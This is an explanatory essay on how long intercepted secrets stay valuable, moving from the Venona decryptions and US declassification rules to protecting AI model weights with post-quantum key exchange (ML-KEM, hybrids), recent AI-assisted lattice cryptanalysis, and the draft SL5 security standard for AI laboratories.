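But old models are also wasteful to run, which matters most in a country with few chips. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, 22 points more than the original GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with little more than a quarter of the computation used for GPT-4. A shortage of chips didn't keep GPT-4 valuable to Chinese developers. It would keep today's models valuable to a rival only if it held back the rival's methods as well as its hardware.

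## The Venona decryptions: why state secrets stay worth reading for longer

A recording of GPT-4's weights is worth little after a few years, but some secrets stay worth reading for decades. The best-documented example is Venona, an American programme that ran until 1980 and decrypted Soviet telegrams sent in the 1940s.

### How the Americans read the telegrams

The US Army started collecting encrypted telegrams between Moscow and its missions abroad in 1939. The Soviets used commercial telegraph lines, so American cable companies could supply copies without a secret tap. The Army kept the telegrams, but according to Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, a declassified NSA article, nobody made a serious attempt to read them until February 1943, because the Army believed the encryption was unbreakable.

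To encrypt a message, a Soviet clerk first replaced each word or phrase with a four-digit number from a codebook. The clerk then added random digits from a one-time pad, a booklet held only by the sender and the receiver, who were supposed to use each page only once. The addition went digit by digit without carrying, so the code number 4713 and the pad digits 2958 gave 6661. Someone who sees only 6661 learns nothing about the code number, however powerful their computer, because any code number could produce 6661 with the right pad digits.

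The protection fails if two telegrams use the same pad digits. Suppose another clerk adds 2958 to the code number 3082 and sends 5930. Subtracting 5930 from 6661 digit by digit gives 1731, which is also the difference between 4713 and 3082. The random digits cancel out, leaving a number that depends only on the codebook. Codebreakers can then attack the code by looking for common words and repeated phrases.

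Cecil Phillips, one of the Venona codebreakers, explains how this happened in an inset in Benson and Warner's *Venona* (1996). For a few months in early 1942, the cryptographic centre of the KGB, the Soviet spy agency, printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pad pages and bound them into different booklets. Phillips gives no reason, but the Cryptologic Almanac attributes the duplication to pressure from the German advance on Moscow. Different Soviet offices then used the same pages, often with different page numbers, and one office was still using duplicate pages in June 1948.

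The American codebreaker Richard Hallock found the first signs of duplicated pad pages in trade messages in autumn 1943. The KGB made the search for duplicates easier in May 1944, when it changed the marker that showed the receiver where to start on the pad, possibly because a White House aide had let slip that the Americans were close to breaking a Soviet code. The new marker was a group of digits from the pad, sent without encryption, so two telegrams with the same marker had probably used the same page.

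### What the telegrams still revealed years later

The linguist Meredith Gardner reconstructed a KGB codebook without seeing a copy, and began reading parts of telegrams in 1946. That December, he decrypted a two-year-old list of the leading scientists on the American atomic bomb project. According to NSA's *Venona Story*, the programme's most important exposures of spies came between 1948 and 1951. Those exposed included Klaus Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg, who had both spied on the bomb project, and the British intelligence officer Kim Philby.

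The wartime telegrams kept most of their value years later because some of the people mentioned in them still had access to secrets. Philby, for example, was posted to Washington from 1949 to 1951, where he regularly received summaries of the Venona translations as part of his job.

Philby and William Weisband, a Soviet agent who worked alongside the codebreakers, probably told Moscow about the duplicated pages. By then, the Soviets had used most of the pages and, as NSA points out, could not get back the messages they had already sent.

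Codebreakers read at least part of about 3,000 telegrams, out of many thousands. How much they could read depended on how many duplicate pages the Soviets had used. They could read 1.8% of the telegrams that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1942, 15% of those from 1943 and 49% of those from 1944. Most of what they read from 1942 and 1943 became readable only after a second breakthrough in 1953 and 1954, about a decade after the KGB had sent it.

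Work on Venona continued until 1980 because the FBI, the CIA and allied services still hoped to identify people who appeared only under code names. In the project's last two years, the NSA translated 39 telegrams for the first time, all at least 30 years old. Some were significant, but mainly for research into past espionage. One reason the NSA stopped was that many of the spies were probably dead or no longer worth pursuing. A spy's name therefore loses value over a career or a lifetime.

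### Where the comparison with today's encryption fails

Venona exploited a flaw in how a factory produced the keys. The one-time pad itself is as mathematically sound as it was in 1942, so telegrams whose pad pages had no duplicate are still unreadable, even with a quantum computer. By contrast, a method that breaks an elliptic curve works on every key for that curve, so an adversary could use it to read a complete recording instead of 2% or 49% of it.

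Venona is good evidence that states keep traffic they can't read and sometimes benefit from it, but it doesn't show how likely today's key exchanges are to be broken. Nobody in 1939 could have predicted the printing error that made the decryptions possible. Venona is also famous because it worked. The Americans never broke the system that Soviet spies in New York used from 1939 to 1941, and few people have heard of those telegrams.

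Venona also worked with fragments. A telegram with half its words missing can still identify a spy, whereas half a model is nearly useless.

### How long the US government keeps secrets

Executive Order 13526 sets the official time limits on American secrets, and Congressional Research Service (2025) still treats it as the governing order. The text published by the Information Security Oversight Office automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. Such a report from May 2001 is therefore declassified on 31 December 2026 unless an agency has obtained an exemption.

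There are nine grounds for an exemption, and most exempted records stay secret for up to 50 years. Two kinds of information can stay secret for up to 75 years, or even longer if a review panel agrees:

- **The identity of a human source.** A foreign government can imprison or kill someone who spied on it decades ago, or punish their family. People are also less likely to become sources if they expect their names to come out while they are alive.
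- **Key design concepts of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.** A bomb design that worked in 1950 still works, and it would save years of effort for a country or group that has no such weapon.

Other exemptions cover American codes and codebreaking, advanced technology in weapon systems, relations with foreign governments, war plans, the protection of the president, and weak points in important installations. Several apply only to plans that "remain in effect" or to "current" vulnerabilities. Disclosure stops being harmful when someone replaces the plan or repairs the weakness, which may take five years or fifty years.

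These limits are only a rough guide to how long a secret can do harm, because officials have more to lose from releasing a document too early than too late. As the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks approached, an official advisory board was still pressing for a review of two sets of records that the 9/11 Commission had compiled, according to *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (brogers, 2026). Some of that delay is probably habit, but information about people can also stay sensitive for decades. When the NSA began publishing the Venona translations in 1995, half a century after the telegrams were sent, it withheld some names to protect people's privacy.

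### Facts that nobody can reproduce

A spy's name stays worth decrypting for longer than an AI model's weights. Other companies soon build models that can do the same things, but a rival agency can't work out a spy's name by hiring better engineers or buying more chips, and no free substitute for it appears over time.

The table compares secrets that an adversary records at the end of 2026 and decrypts at the three possible break dates. The weights have an illustrative half-life of 12 months, as in the earlier table for GPT-4. The other rows show how many years of official secrecy remain.

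| Recorded at the end of 2026 | Break in 2029 | Break in 2036 | Break in 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model weights | 12.5% of value left | 0.1% of value left | 0.0001% of value left |
| Ordinary classified record (25 years) | 22 years left | 15 years left | 5 years left |
| Exempted record (50 years) | 47 years left | 40 years left | 30 years left |
| Human source or key weapons design (75 years) | 72 years left | 65 years left | 55 years left |

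Every kind of state secret in the table would still be sensitive at the latest of the three break dates, but losing the weights would be serious only in the first column. A foreign ministry that replaced its encryption tomorrow would already be too late for all three dates, while a laboratory that did the same would have little to fear from a break in 2036.

This also affects which parts of its archive an intelligence agency would decrypt first. In 2036, an agency with one quantum computer would get more from ten-year-old diplomatic messages than from a ten-year-old model. It would probably leave the model until later, by which time the model would have lost what little value it had left.

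Weapons designs complicate the contrast, because they are also a capability, and several countries have developed nuclear weapons independently. The designs stay sensitive because nobody publishes a free substitute and because a bomb built from an old design is still lethal. By the same reasoning, a model whose main danger is that it can help build such a weapon should stay sensitive for as long as the weapon's design does.

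### Models trained on classified data

The clearest case of weights that could stay sensitive for decades is a model trained on classified documents. In May 2026, the US military agreed with seven technology companies to use their AI on classified systems, according to Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026). Using a model this way doesn't make its weights secret, because the weights don't change when the model processes a document to answer a question.

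Training is different because it changes the weights. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to train copies of commercial models on classified data in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would need a security clearance to see it. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* points out that the models could then contain surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which creates a new security risk.

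A model trained on ordinary classified reports may have memorised parts of them, so its weights have to stay secret for at least 25 years, and for up to 75 if any of the reports identify a human source. A developer can't tell exactly which passages the model has memorised, so the safe choice is to keep all the weights secret for the longest period that applies to anything in the training data.

Retiring the model doesn't shorten that period. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was about to replace one supplier's models across all its classified work and had begun using "military-tuned" models. If that tuning involves classified data, which it may not, the Pentagon might use a model for a year and then have to protect old copies of it for another 24.

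The secrets may also be in a file much smaller than the model. Developers often specialise a model by training a small set of additional weights, which can take up less than a gigabyte. A single key exchange could cover the whole transfer, even on an SSH connection that runs a new exchange after every gigabyte. The adversary would also need the original model, but by then it may be years old and easy to get, or it may have been open-weight from the start.

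### Users' conversations and the laboratory's passwords

People tell chatbots about illnesses, legal trouble and plans for their companies. A business plan may be harmless after two years, but a medical history can embarrass someone or expose them to blackmail for the rest of their life. These conversations are sent between the user and the laboratory, and again whenever the laboratory copies its records to another site. The weights don't contain them unless the developer trains on them, in which case the model may memorise some.

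Reading everyone's conversations from recordings of their individual sessions would take at least one quantum computation per user, but reading one person's is feasible. At 20 minutes per key, a fast quantum computer could open 1,000 of a minister's recorded sessions in two weeks. A bulk copy of the laboratory's records is a much better target, because one key could open millions of conversations. The adversary would still have its recording if a user or the laboratory later deleted the originals, just as the Americans still had the Soviet telegrams.

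Passwords and other credentials usually lose their value soonest, because their owner can replace them at any time. A password that the laboratory changes every 90 days is useless to someone who decrypts it in 2029. The main exception is a key that encrypts stored files. Changing it protects new files, but the old key still opens any copies of the old files that someone has already taken. Credentials aren't part of the weights, although they may travel over the same connection.

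### Research methods and RAND's report

An AI laboratory's research methods can be worth more than any one of its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research institute RAND, studies how to protect them. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques and design know-how that substantially improve AI systems, such as a better architecture, training procedure or way of running a finished model. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method doesn't give a thief a working model immediately, but a thief with enough chips, data and skilled staff can use it in every later model.

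The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before it was published could have made every language model they trained much more useful, even though the theft would not have given them a new model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. A method loses its value when something better replaces it or when other researchers discover it independently. They cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold per year. A secret method that cuts computation threefold is thus worth about one year of average progress. At the more recent sixfold rate, it would be worth about seven months. But if nobody else finds the method, its owner can combine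 it with published improvements and keep the advantage longer.

The weights reveal only some of a laboratory's methods, since most of the training procedure is in code, documents, chat messages and the researchers' heads. An adversary who records only the large transfers between data centres will miss most of the procedure. A message that explains an important training trick may be only a few kilobytes long and looks like any other message, so the adversary would have to record nearly all the laboratory's office traffic and search it after decryption. Once they find the right connection, they probably need to break only one key to read it.

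The laboratory therefore needs to protect more than the links that carry weights. Video calls between researchers and connections to their code servers can expose methods that remain useful after the current model is obsolete.

Late decryption is still a slow way to steal a method. The 20 experts who took part in the RAND study rated spying through people as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers, and one important idea can leak in an overheard phone call. A rival who hires a researcher or recruits an insider can get the method this year. Recorded traffic matters most for methods that stay secret despite these risks, and those are probably few.

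RAND's report groups protective measures into five security levels and lists post-quantum encryption at the fourth, a level that should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. That placement fits the threat, since it is mostly states that can record traffic on a large scale and break its keys. But the fourth level also includes radio shielding, soundproof rooms and strict travel rules. Some of these take a long time to introduce, and a laboratory has no reason to wait for them before it replaces its key exchange.

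## NIST's post-quantum standards and how they replace the vulnerable step

ML-KEM replaces the vulnerable key exchange. In 2016, NIST asked cryptographers for public-key methods that would withstand quantum computers. It received 82 candidates and picked four after three rounds of review. Three of the four are for signatures, and ML-KEM is the only one that lets two machines agree on a key. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) specifies it. The rest of the connection, including the AES encryption of the data, stays the same.

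In a Diffie–Hellman exchange, both machines contribute a secret number. With ML-KEM, one machine sends a public key, and the other uses it to encrypt a random secret and sends the result back. The old RSA method worked similarly, but with ML-KEM the first machine normally makes a new key pair for each connection, which preserves forward secrecy.

### Sending one bit with noisy equations

ML-KEM relies on a problem called learning with errors, which the computer scientist Oded Regev introduced in 2005. A computer can easily solve a thousand equations with a thousand unknowns, but the usual method fails if the result of every equation is slightly wrong.

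A toy version needs only two unknowns. All arithmetic keeps just the last two digits, so 392 becomes 92. The receiver picks two secret numbers, x = 7 and y = 4, and publishes the four equations in the left column. Only the receiver knows the other two columns.

| Published equation | Exact result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 23x + 61y ≈ 6 | 5 | +1 |
| 48x + 9y ≈ 71 | 72 | −1 |
| 70x + 35y ≈ 31 | 30 | +1 |
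| 15x + 88y ≈ 56 | 57 | −1 |

The sender wants to send a single bit, a 1.

1. The sender secretly chooses some of the equations, say all but the second, and adds them up. This gives 8x + 84y ≈ 93.
2. To send a 0, the sender would leave the 93 alone. To send a 1, they add 50, which gives 43. They send the numbers 8, 84 and 43.
3. The receiver puts in the secret numbers: 8 × 7 + 84 × 4 = 392, which becomes 92. Subtracting 92 from 43 gives −49, which is the same as 51.
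4. 51 is close to 50, so the bit is 1. If the sender had sent a 0, the receiver would have got 93 − 92 = 1, which is close to 0.

The receiver can tell a 0 from a 1 without removing the noise, as long as the errors in the three chosen equations add up to less than 25. Here they add up to 1.

An eavesdropper who wants x and y could treat the first two equations as exact. To eliminate y, they multiply the first equation by 9 and the second by 61, then subtract. This also multiplies the errors, so two errors of 1 become a single error of 70. The eavesdropper gets x = 37 and y = 55. Using those values on the message gives 27, which is about halfway between 0 and 50, so they can't determine the bit.

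With numbers this small, the eavesdropper could try all 10,000 pairs of x and y, or all 16 ways to choose from four equations. ML-KEM-768, the middle of three sizes, has 768 secret numbers and works with remainders after division by 3,329. Even if each error could take only two values, there would be 2⁷⁶⁸ combinations to try. The sender also adds fresh noise, so working out how they combined the equations is another problem of the same kind.

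The best attacks improve greatly on guessing by treating the equations as a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and searching for the grid point closest to a given one. No published attack of this kind comes close to breaking ML-KEM in practice, on ordinary or quantum computers.

### How ML-KEM agrees on a key

ML-KEM arranges its numbers in blocks of 256 and multiplies whole blocks by a fixed rule, so 256 coefficients produce 256 equations. ML-KEM-768 uses three blocks of secret numbers and ML-KEM-1024 uses four. Written out in full, the equations of ML-KEM-768 would have 768 × 768 = 589,824 coefficients, but the block rule needs only 2,304. The rule makes ML-KEM fast, but it also gives the lattice a regular structure that an attacker might be able to exploit.

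The exchange has three steps:

1. **Key generation.** The first machine expands a random 32-byte seed into the coefficients. It picks small secret numbers and small errors, computes the noisy results, and sends those results and the seed as its public key.
2. **Encapsulation.** The second machine picks a random 256-bit value. It hashes this value together with a fingerprint of the public key, which produces both the shared secret and the randomness for the encryption. It then encrypts the 256-bit value, one bit per number in a block, and sends the ciphertext.
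3. **Decapsulation.** The first machine uses its secret numbers to recover the 256 bits, as in the toy example, and hashes them to get the same shared secret.

The first machine also re-encrypts the recovered bits and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. If they differ, it uses an unrelated random-looking secret instead, and the connection fails. Without this check, an attacker could send slightly altered ciphertexts, see which ones still worked, and learn about the private key from the results.

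If the errors add up to too much, the two machines get different secrets. For ML-KEM-768, the chance of this is 2 to the power −164.8, or less than one in 10⁴⁹.

| Size in bytes | X25519 | ML-KEM-768 | ML-KEM-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public key (first message) | 32 | 1,184 | 1,568 |
| Ciphertext or second key share (reply) | 32 | 1,088 | 1,568 |
| Private key | 32 | 2,400 | 3,168 |
| Shared secret | 32 | 32 | 32 |

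NIST intends ML-KEM-768 to be about as hard to break as AES with a 192-bit key, and ML-KEM-1024 as hard as AES with a 256-bit key.

### Combining ML-KEM with an elliptic curve

Many connections use ML-KEM together with an elliptic curve. The internet standard for this in TLS comes from Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, in *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, published in August 2026. Its most widely used version is X25519MLKEM768, and it works as follows:

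- The client sends 1,216 bytes, made up of its ML-KEM-768 public key and its 32-byte X25519 key share.
- The server replies with 1,120 bytes, made up of the ML-KEM ciphertext and its own X25519 key share.
- Both machines now have two 32-byte secrets. They join them end to end, with the ML-KEM secret first, and put all 64 bytes through the procedure that TLS already uses to derive session keys.

That procedure mixes every byte into the result. An adversary who breaks X25519 learns the last 32 bytes, but the first 32 still have 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and a guess wrong by one bit gives a completely different session key. The same is true if the adversary breaks ML-KEM first, so decrypting the recording requires breaking both.

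The order of the two secrets follows from US federal rules, which accept a combined key if an approved method produced the first part. Certified software for X25519 is harder to find, so the version that uses it puts the post-quantum secret first. The two versions that use the government curves P-256 and P-384 put the curve secret first, so their curve software needs certification.

For the 2-terabyte checkpoint in the earlier example, switching from X25519 to the hybrid would add 2,272 bytes to the key shares, about a billionth of the file.

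A hybrid doesn't protect against a fault that affects both halves. Both usually take their random numbers from the same generator, so an adversary who can predict its output can compute both secrets. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also warn that their security analysis depends on how TLS hashes its handshake messages, and that engineers can't assume the same combination is safe in another protocol.

### Hybrids or ML-KEM-1024 alone

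The main argument for a hybrid is that ML-KEM is young, and new public-key methods sometimes fail suddenly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives the example of SIKE, another candidate in NIST's selection process, which researchers broke completely in an hour on a laptop. An attacker could then have decrypted every recorded session that relied on SIKE alone, but sessions that used a hybrid would have been as safe as ordinary elliptic-curve traffic.

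The NSA has chosen ML-KEM-1024 as the only method for agreeing on keys in the US national security systems it oversees. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026) lists it among the algorithms that commercial products must use to protect those systems from quantum attack. Using ML-KEM alone, rather than alongside an elliptic curve, means less code to write, test and certify, and avoids a later migration to remove the curve. An agency whose secrets must last 25 years or more also gains little from a curve that a quantum computer may break in ten years.

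Model weights lose most of their value within a few years, and X25519 may remain secure for that long. X25519 is therefore more useful to an AI laboratory than to the NSA, and it adds almost no overhead. It would be less useful if the undisclosed weakness that AI models found this year affects it, though even the rumoured attack would cost about $100 million per key.

A laboratory can also use the third hybrid that Kwiatkowski and colleagues define, which combines the larger ML-KEM-1024 with the elliptic curve P-384. This hybrid would keep about 128 bits of security under the rumoured attack. It sends 1,665 bytes in each direction, and for transfers of terabytes there is no good reason to choose a smaller hybrid to save a few hundred bytes.

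### The other algorithms and their status

| Algorithm | Purpose | Mathematics | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM (FIPS 203) | Agreeing on keys | Structured lattices | Standard since August 2024 |
| ML-DSA (FIPS 204) | Signatures | Structured lattices | Standard since August 2024 |
| SLH-DSA (FIPS 205) | Signatures | Hash functions | Standard since August 2024 |
| FN-DSA (FIPS 206) | Signatures | Structured lattices | In development |
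| HQC | Agreeing on keys | Error-correcting codes | Selected in March 2025 |

ML-DSA is the general-purpose signature method. SLH-DSA has larger and slower signatures, but its security depends only on hash functions, which cryptographers understand very well, so it would remain secure if lattice cryptography were broken.

FN-DSA has taken longer than planned. Perlner's *FIPS 206 Status Update* (2025) described NIST's draft as basically written and awaiting approval. In June 2026, *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), a status page that NIST keeps up to date, still listed it as in development. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a new panel of 21 cryptographers who assess discoveries like this year's. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (30 November 2026) counted only ML-KEM and ML-DSA as NIST's current structured-lattice standards.

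HQC is the backup for ML-KEM. It hides the secret behind deliberate errors in an error-correcting code, so an attack on the lattice problem behind ML-KEM would probably not break it. According to SecurityWeek, NIST planned to release a draft HQC standard in early 2026 and the final one in 2027. If ML-KEM failed today, laboratories would not yet have a finished NIST standard to switch to.

Of these five, only ML-KEM and HQC can protect a transfer that someone records now. The other three are for signatures, and forging a signature in 2035 can't reveal what a server sent in 2026. Switching only some devices to the new key exchange also helps. Stern calculates that if 99% of devices have switched, 98% of connections are safe, because both ends have to support the new method (0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98). But one device that still accepts old signatures can leave a way into the whole network.

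### The attack on HAWK

All of this depends on lattice problems being hard, and AI models have produced two important results on lattices this year.

HAWK was a candidate in a later NIST competition for additional signature methods. Its designers disguised a very regular lattice with a transformation, which served as the private key. HAWK is secure only if nobody can work out how the disguised lattice matches the original. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice would allow a faster attack, but they had not found one.

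Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the symmetry. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June 2026 and published the attack in July. Several copies of the model read the literature, tried ideas and ran calculations for about 60 hours, which cost roughly $100,000. One copy rejected the decisive idea as infeasible before another made it work. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly advised on organising the project.

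The attack reduces the work needed to recover a private key. The Hacker News (2026) reports the estimates for the two larger versions.

| Version | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

An ordinary computer can manage 2³⁸ steps, or about 275 billion, and Anthropic published code that recovers HAWK-256 keys. The two larger versions remain impractical to attack. Anthropic describes the result as halving HAWK's key strength, although the exponents in the table fall by only 28% to 41%.

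HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition. Larger keys would have restored its security, but at the expense of the efficiency that made it attractive. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of those attempts, thinks only one modest step was missing.

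That makes the discovery less surprising, but it is hardly reassuring about other methods. Two rounds of expert review missed the attack, even though its main ideas had already been published. Many other cryptographic proposals have probably received less attention than HAWK.

ML-KEM's security depends on learning with errors and it does not use HAWK's disguise, so an attacker cannot exploit the hidden symmetry against it. Ducas says HAWK's designers went "one step too far" for efficiency compared with the standardised methods. He helped design the method that became ML-KEM, so he has a stake in the comparison, but Anthropic agrees that the attack is specific to HAWK.

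Mythos Preview also sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened version uses 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, and the full cipher is unaffected. AES encrypts the recorded weights, but the attack requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ pieces of data that the attacker has chosen. The recorded checkpoint consists of about 2³⁷ AES blocks, and the attacker chose none of them.

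### The lattice papers of November 2026

Anthropic's second result is more relevant to ML-KEM. On 30 November, the company published several papers on lattices produced with unreleased Claude models. It had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of learning with errors on structured lattices, the family that includes ML-KEM, much faster than expected when the blocks are very large.

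According to CIRG, the running time for a fixed number of blocks is about

n^(c × log n),

where n is the size of each block and c is a constant. Cryptographers call this quasi-polynomial. The time grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old attack takes 2¹⁵⁰ steps at a block size of 256 and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Each time the block size doubles, the old attack's exponent doubles, while the new attack's exponent grows only as the square of the logarithm of the block size.

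| Block size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 512 | 2³⁰⁰ | 2¹²⁶⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2⁶⁰⁰ | 2¹⁵⁶³ |
| 2,048 | 2¹²⁰⁰ | 2¹⁸⁹¹ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁴⁰⁰ | 2²²⁵⁰ |

In this example, the new attack becomes the better one only at a block size of 4,096, where both are hopeless anyway.

ML-KEM's block size is 256 in all three versions. NIST makes the method stronger by adding blocks instead of enlarging them, and the new attack gets much slower as the number of blocks rises. CIRG estimated that breaking ML-KEM-512, the smallest version, which has two blocks, would take the attack far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. Previously known attacks need far less work and are still impractical.

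Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that the standardised methods use block sizes of 256, 512 or 1,024, all far below the sizes at which the attack would be worthwhile. Only FN-DSA uses 512 and 1,024. It gets stronger by using larger blocks, but the new attack becomes more useful as blocks grow, so the result is probably more worrying for FN-DSA than for ML-KEM.

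Some findings favour lattices. Anthropic found no faster attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice method, and no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack ML-KEM's regular blocks. In *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Otto (2026) reports that three of the papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. Methods based on them are slower, but CIRG thinks they may offer fewer openings for attack.

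### How far cryptographers trust ML-KEM now

None of the cryptographers who have commented expects the new algorithm in its present form to break ML-KEM. In *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough* (Shao, 2026), Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell University says that running it would take "a computer much larger than the observable universe". He still takes it seriously because it uses ideas that cryptographers had not known about and are only starting to understand. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who co-led the team behind two of NIST's standards, thinks the algorithm is so far from breaking ML-KEM that it's too early to name a single breakthrough that would close the gap.

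CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but leaves open whether they will make the methods in use easier to break. It also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic puzzles are. Both lines of research on structured lattices are advancing, but neither has produced a practical attack.

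Several of the people offering reassurance designed the standards or built careers on lattices, and Anthropic gains from making its models look impressive. But the papers are public, and anyone who found a practical attack on ML-KEM would become famous. The estimate for ML-KEM-512 also leaves enough margin that a moderate error in it wouldn't matter. It is harder to judge how fast the ideas will improve. Anthropic is somewhat less confident than before in the mathematics over the long run, but still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key methods available.

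CIRG recommends continuing the migration, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also recommends using the highest security level an application can support, using hybrids of methods with different mathematical foundations, and building systems in which engineers can replace one method quickly. Ryan advises people who already use ML-KEM to change nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce a mistake that exposes data immediately.

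How long ML-KEM must remain secure depends on what it protects. Most weights need only a few years of secrecy, and ML-KEM is unlikely to fail that soon. A model trained on classified documents may need 25 to 75 years. Cryptographers have studied learning with errors for only 21 years, and they now have AI models to help them attack it.

### If someone breaks ML-KEM after the migration

Breaking ML-KEM would expose recordings in the same way as breaking X25519. How soon recordings could be exposed depends on which methods the laboratory used. The table gives the year a recording becomes readable in three hypothetical cases.

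| Key exchange | X25519 falls in 2036, ML-KEM holds | ML-KEM falls in 2030, X25519 in 2036 | X25519 falls in 2029, ML-KEM in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 alone | 2036 | 2036 | 2029 |
| ML-KEM alone | Never | 2030 | 2040 |
| Hybrid of the two | Never | 2036 | 2040 |

The hybrid always lasts as long as the stronger of its two halves. In the middle case, that is six years longer than ML-KEM alone. Suppose the laboratory sent the model at the end of 2027 and its value halves every 12 months. If ML-KEM alone protected the weights, they would still have 12.5% of their value when the adversary read them at the end of 2030. The hybrid would delay that until the end of 2036, when about 0.2% would remain.

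This gain depends on someone breaking ML-KEM with ordinary computers. If the attack needs a large quantum computer, as Anthropic's does, the computer's owner could almost certainly break X25519 too, so X25519 would add no protection. Both halves could also be broken around the same time if AI models make rapid progress on both kinds of mathematics. Combining ML-KEM with HQC would protect better against quantum attacks, because the adversary would have to solve two unrelated problems that are both supposed to resist quantum computers. Laboratories will have to wait for the HQC standard before they can use a NIST-approved version of this combination.

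If ML-KEM were broken, a laboratory using it would have to migrate again, and every model it sent in the meantime would be exposed. Migration might take days if the laboratory can change its key exchange with a software setting, or years if it built ML-KEM into network hardware. NIST reviews the standard every five years, with the next regular review due in 2029, and has promised an earlier review if someone finds a mathematical weakness.

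A state has little reason today to record post-quantum sessions, because nobody knows of a practical attack that would decrypt them. But storing a copy of the checkpoint on tape costs only about $10, so a state that expects AI to make rapid progress in mathematics might record transfers from the leading laboratories whatever key exchange they use.

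## The SL5 standard and the encryption of links between sites

ML-KEM protects a model's weights only if every connection that carries them uses it. A transfer between two sites can pass through several layers of encryption, often run by different teams or suppliers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most demanding public proposal for securing such transfers.

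SL5 is the highest of five security levels for AI developers that RAND described in 2024. It is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A nonprofit task force wrote the draft SL5 standard with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no laboratory has to follow it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier laboratories falls short of SL5.

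### What the draft requires between sites

The strictest rules apply to "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that hold the models a developer considers most in need of protection. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. The draft doesn't specify the maximum rate, but at 100 kilobits per second, for example, a 2-terabyte checkpoint would take about five years to transfer out.

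Developers may not connect two enclaves directly by network. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks. This isn't slow for a finished model, because a courier who drives 2 terabytes to another site in eight hours moves data at an average of about 560 megabits per second. The restriction is a much bigger problem for training one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest exchanging updates once a day by disk, but they call the idea speculative and accept that such training may prove infeasible.

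Outside the enclaves, a wider network with no connection to the internet links the developer's facilities. It carries code, model outputs and research data, and lower-risk models can run on it. Every link between facilities needs two network encryptors in series, from different suppliers. These devices sit at the edge of a site and encrypt everything leaving it. Both need cryptographic modules validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard that includes requirements for resisting physical attempts to extract a device's keys.

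Enclave traffic that leaves the shielded area also has to run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if it is encrypted. Secure government facilities normally need such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

### Which of these rules stop a recording

The draft SL5 standard doesn't require post-quantum algorithms, and it never mentions quantum computers or ML-KEM. FIPS validation doesn't ensure post-quantum encryption either, because NIST still approves elliptic-curve key exchange, so two validated encryptors from different suppliers could both use it.

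In that case, the adversary would have to break two keys instead of one. A fast quantum computer could break both in under an hour. If both encryptors used 256-bit curves, the rumoured mathematical attack would cost about $200 million, well within the budget that SL5 assumes. Using two suppliers protects against a flaw in one supplier's product. It would also help protect recorded traffic from later decryption if the two encryptors got their keys by unrelated methods, but the draft doesn't require that.

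| Rule | Effect on someone recording the line | Main threat it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Physical media for large transfers | Weights never cross the line | Theft over the network |
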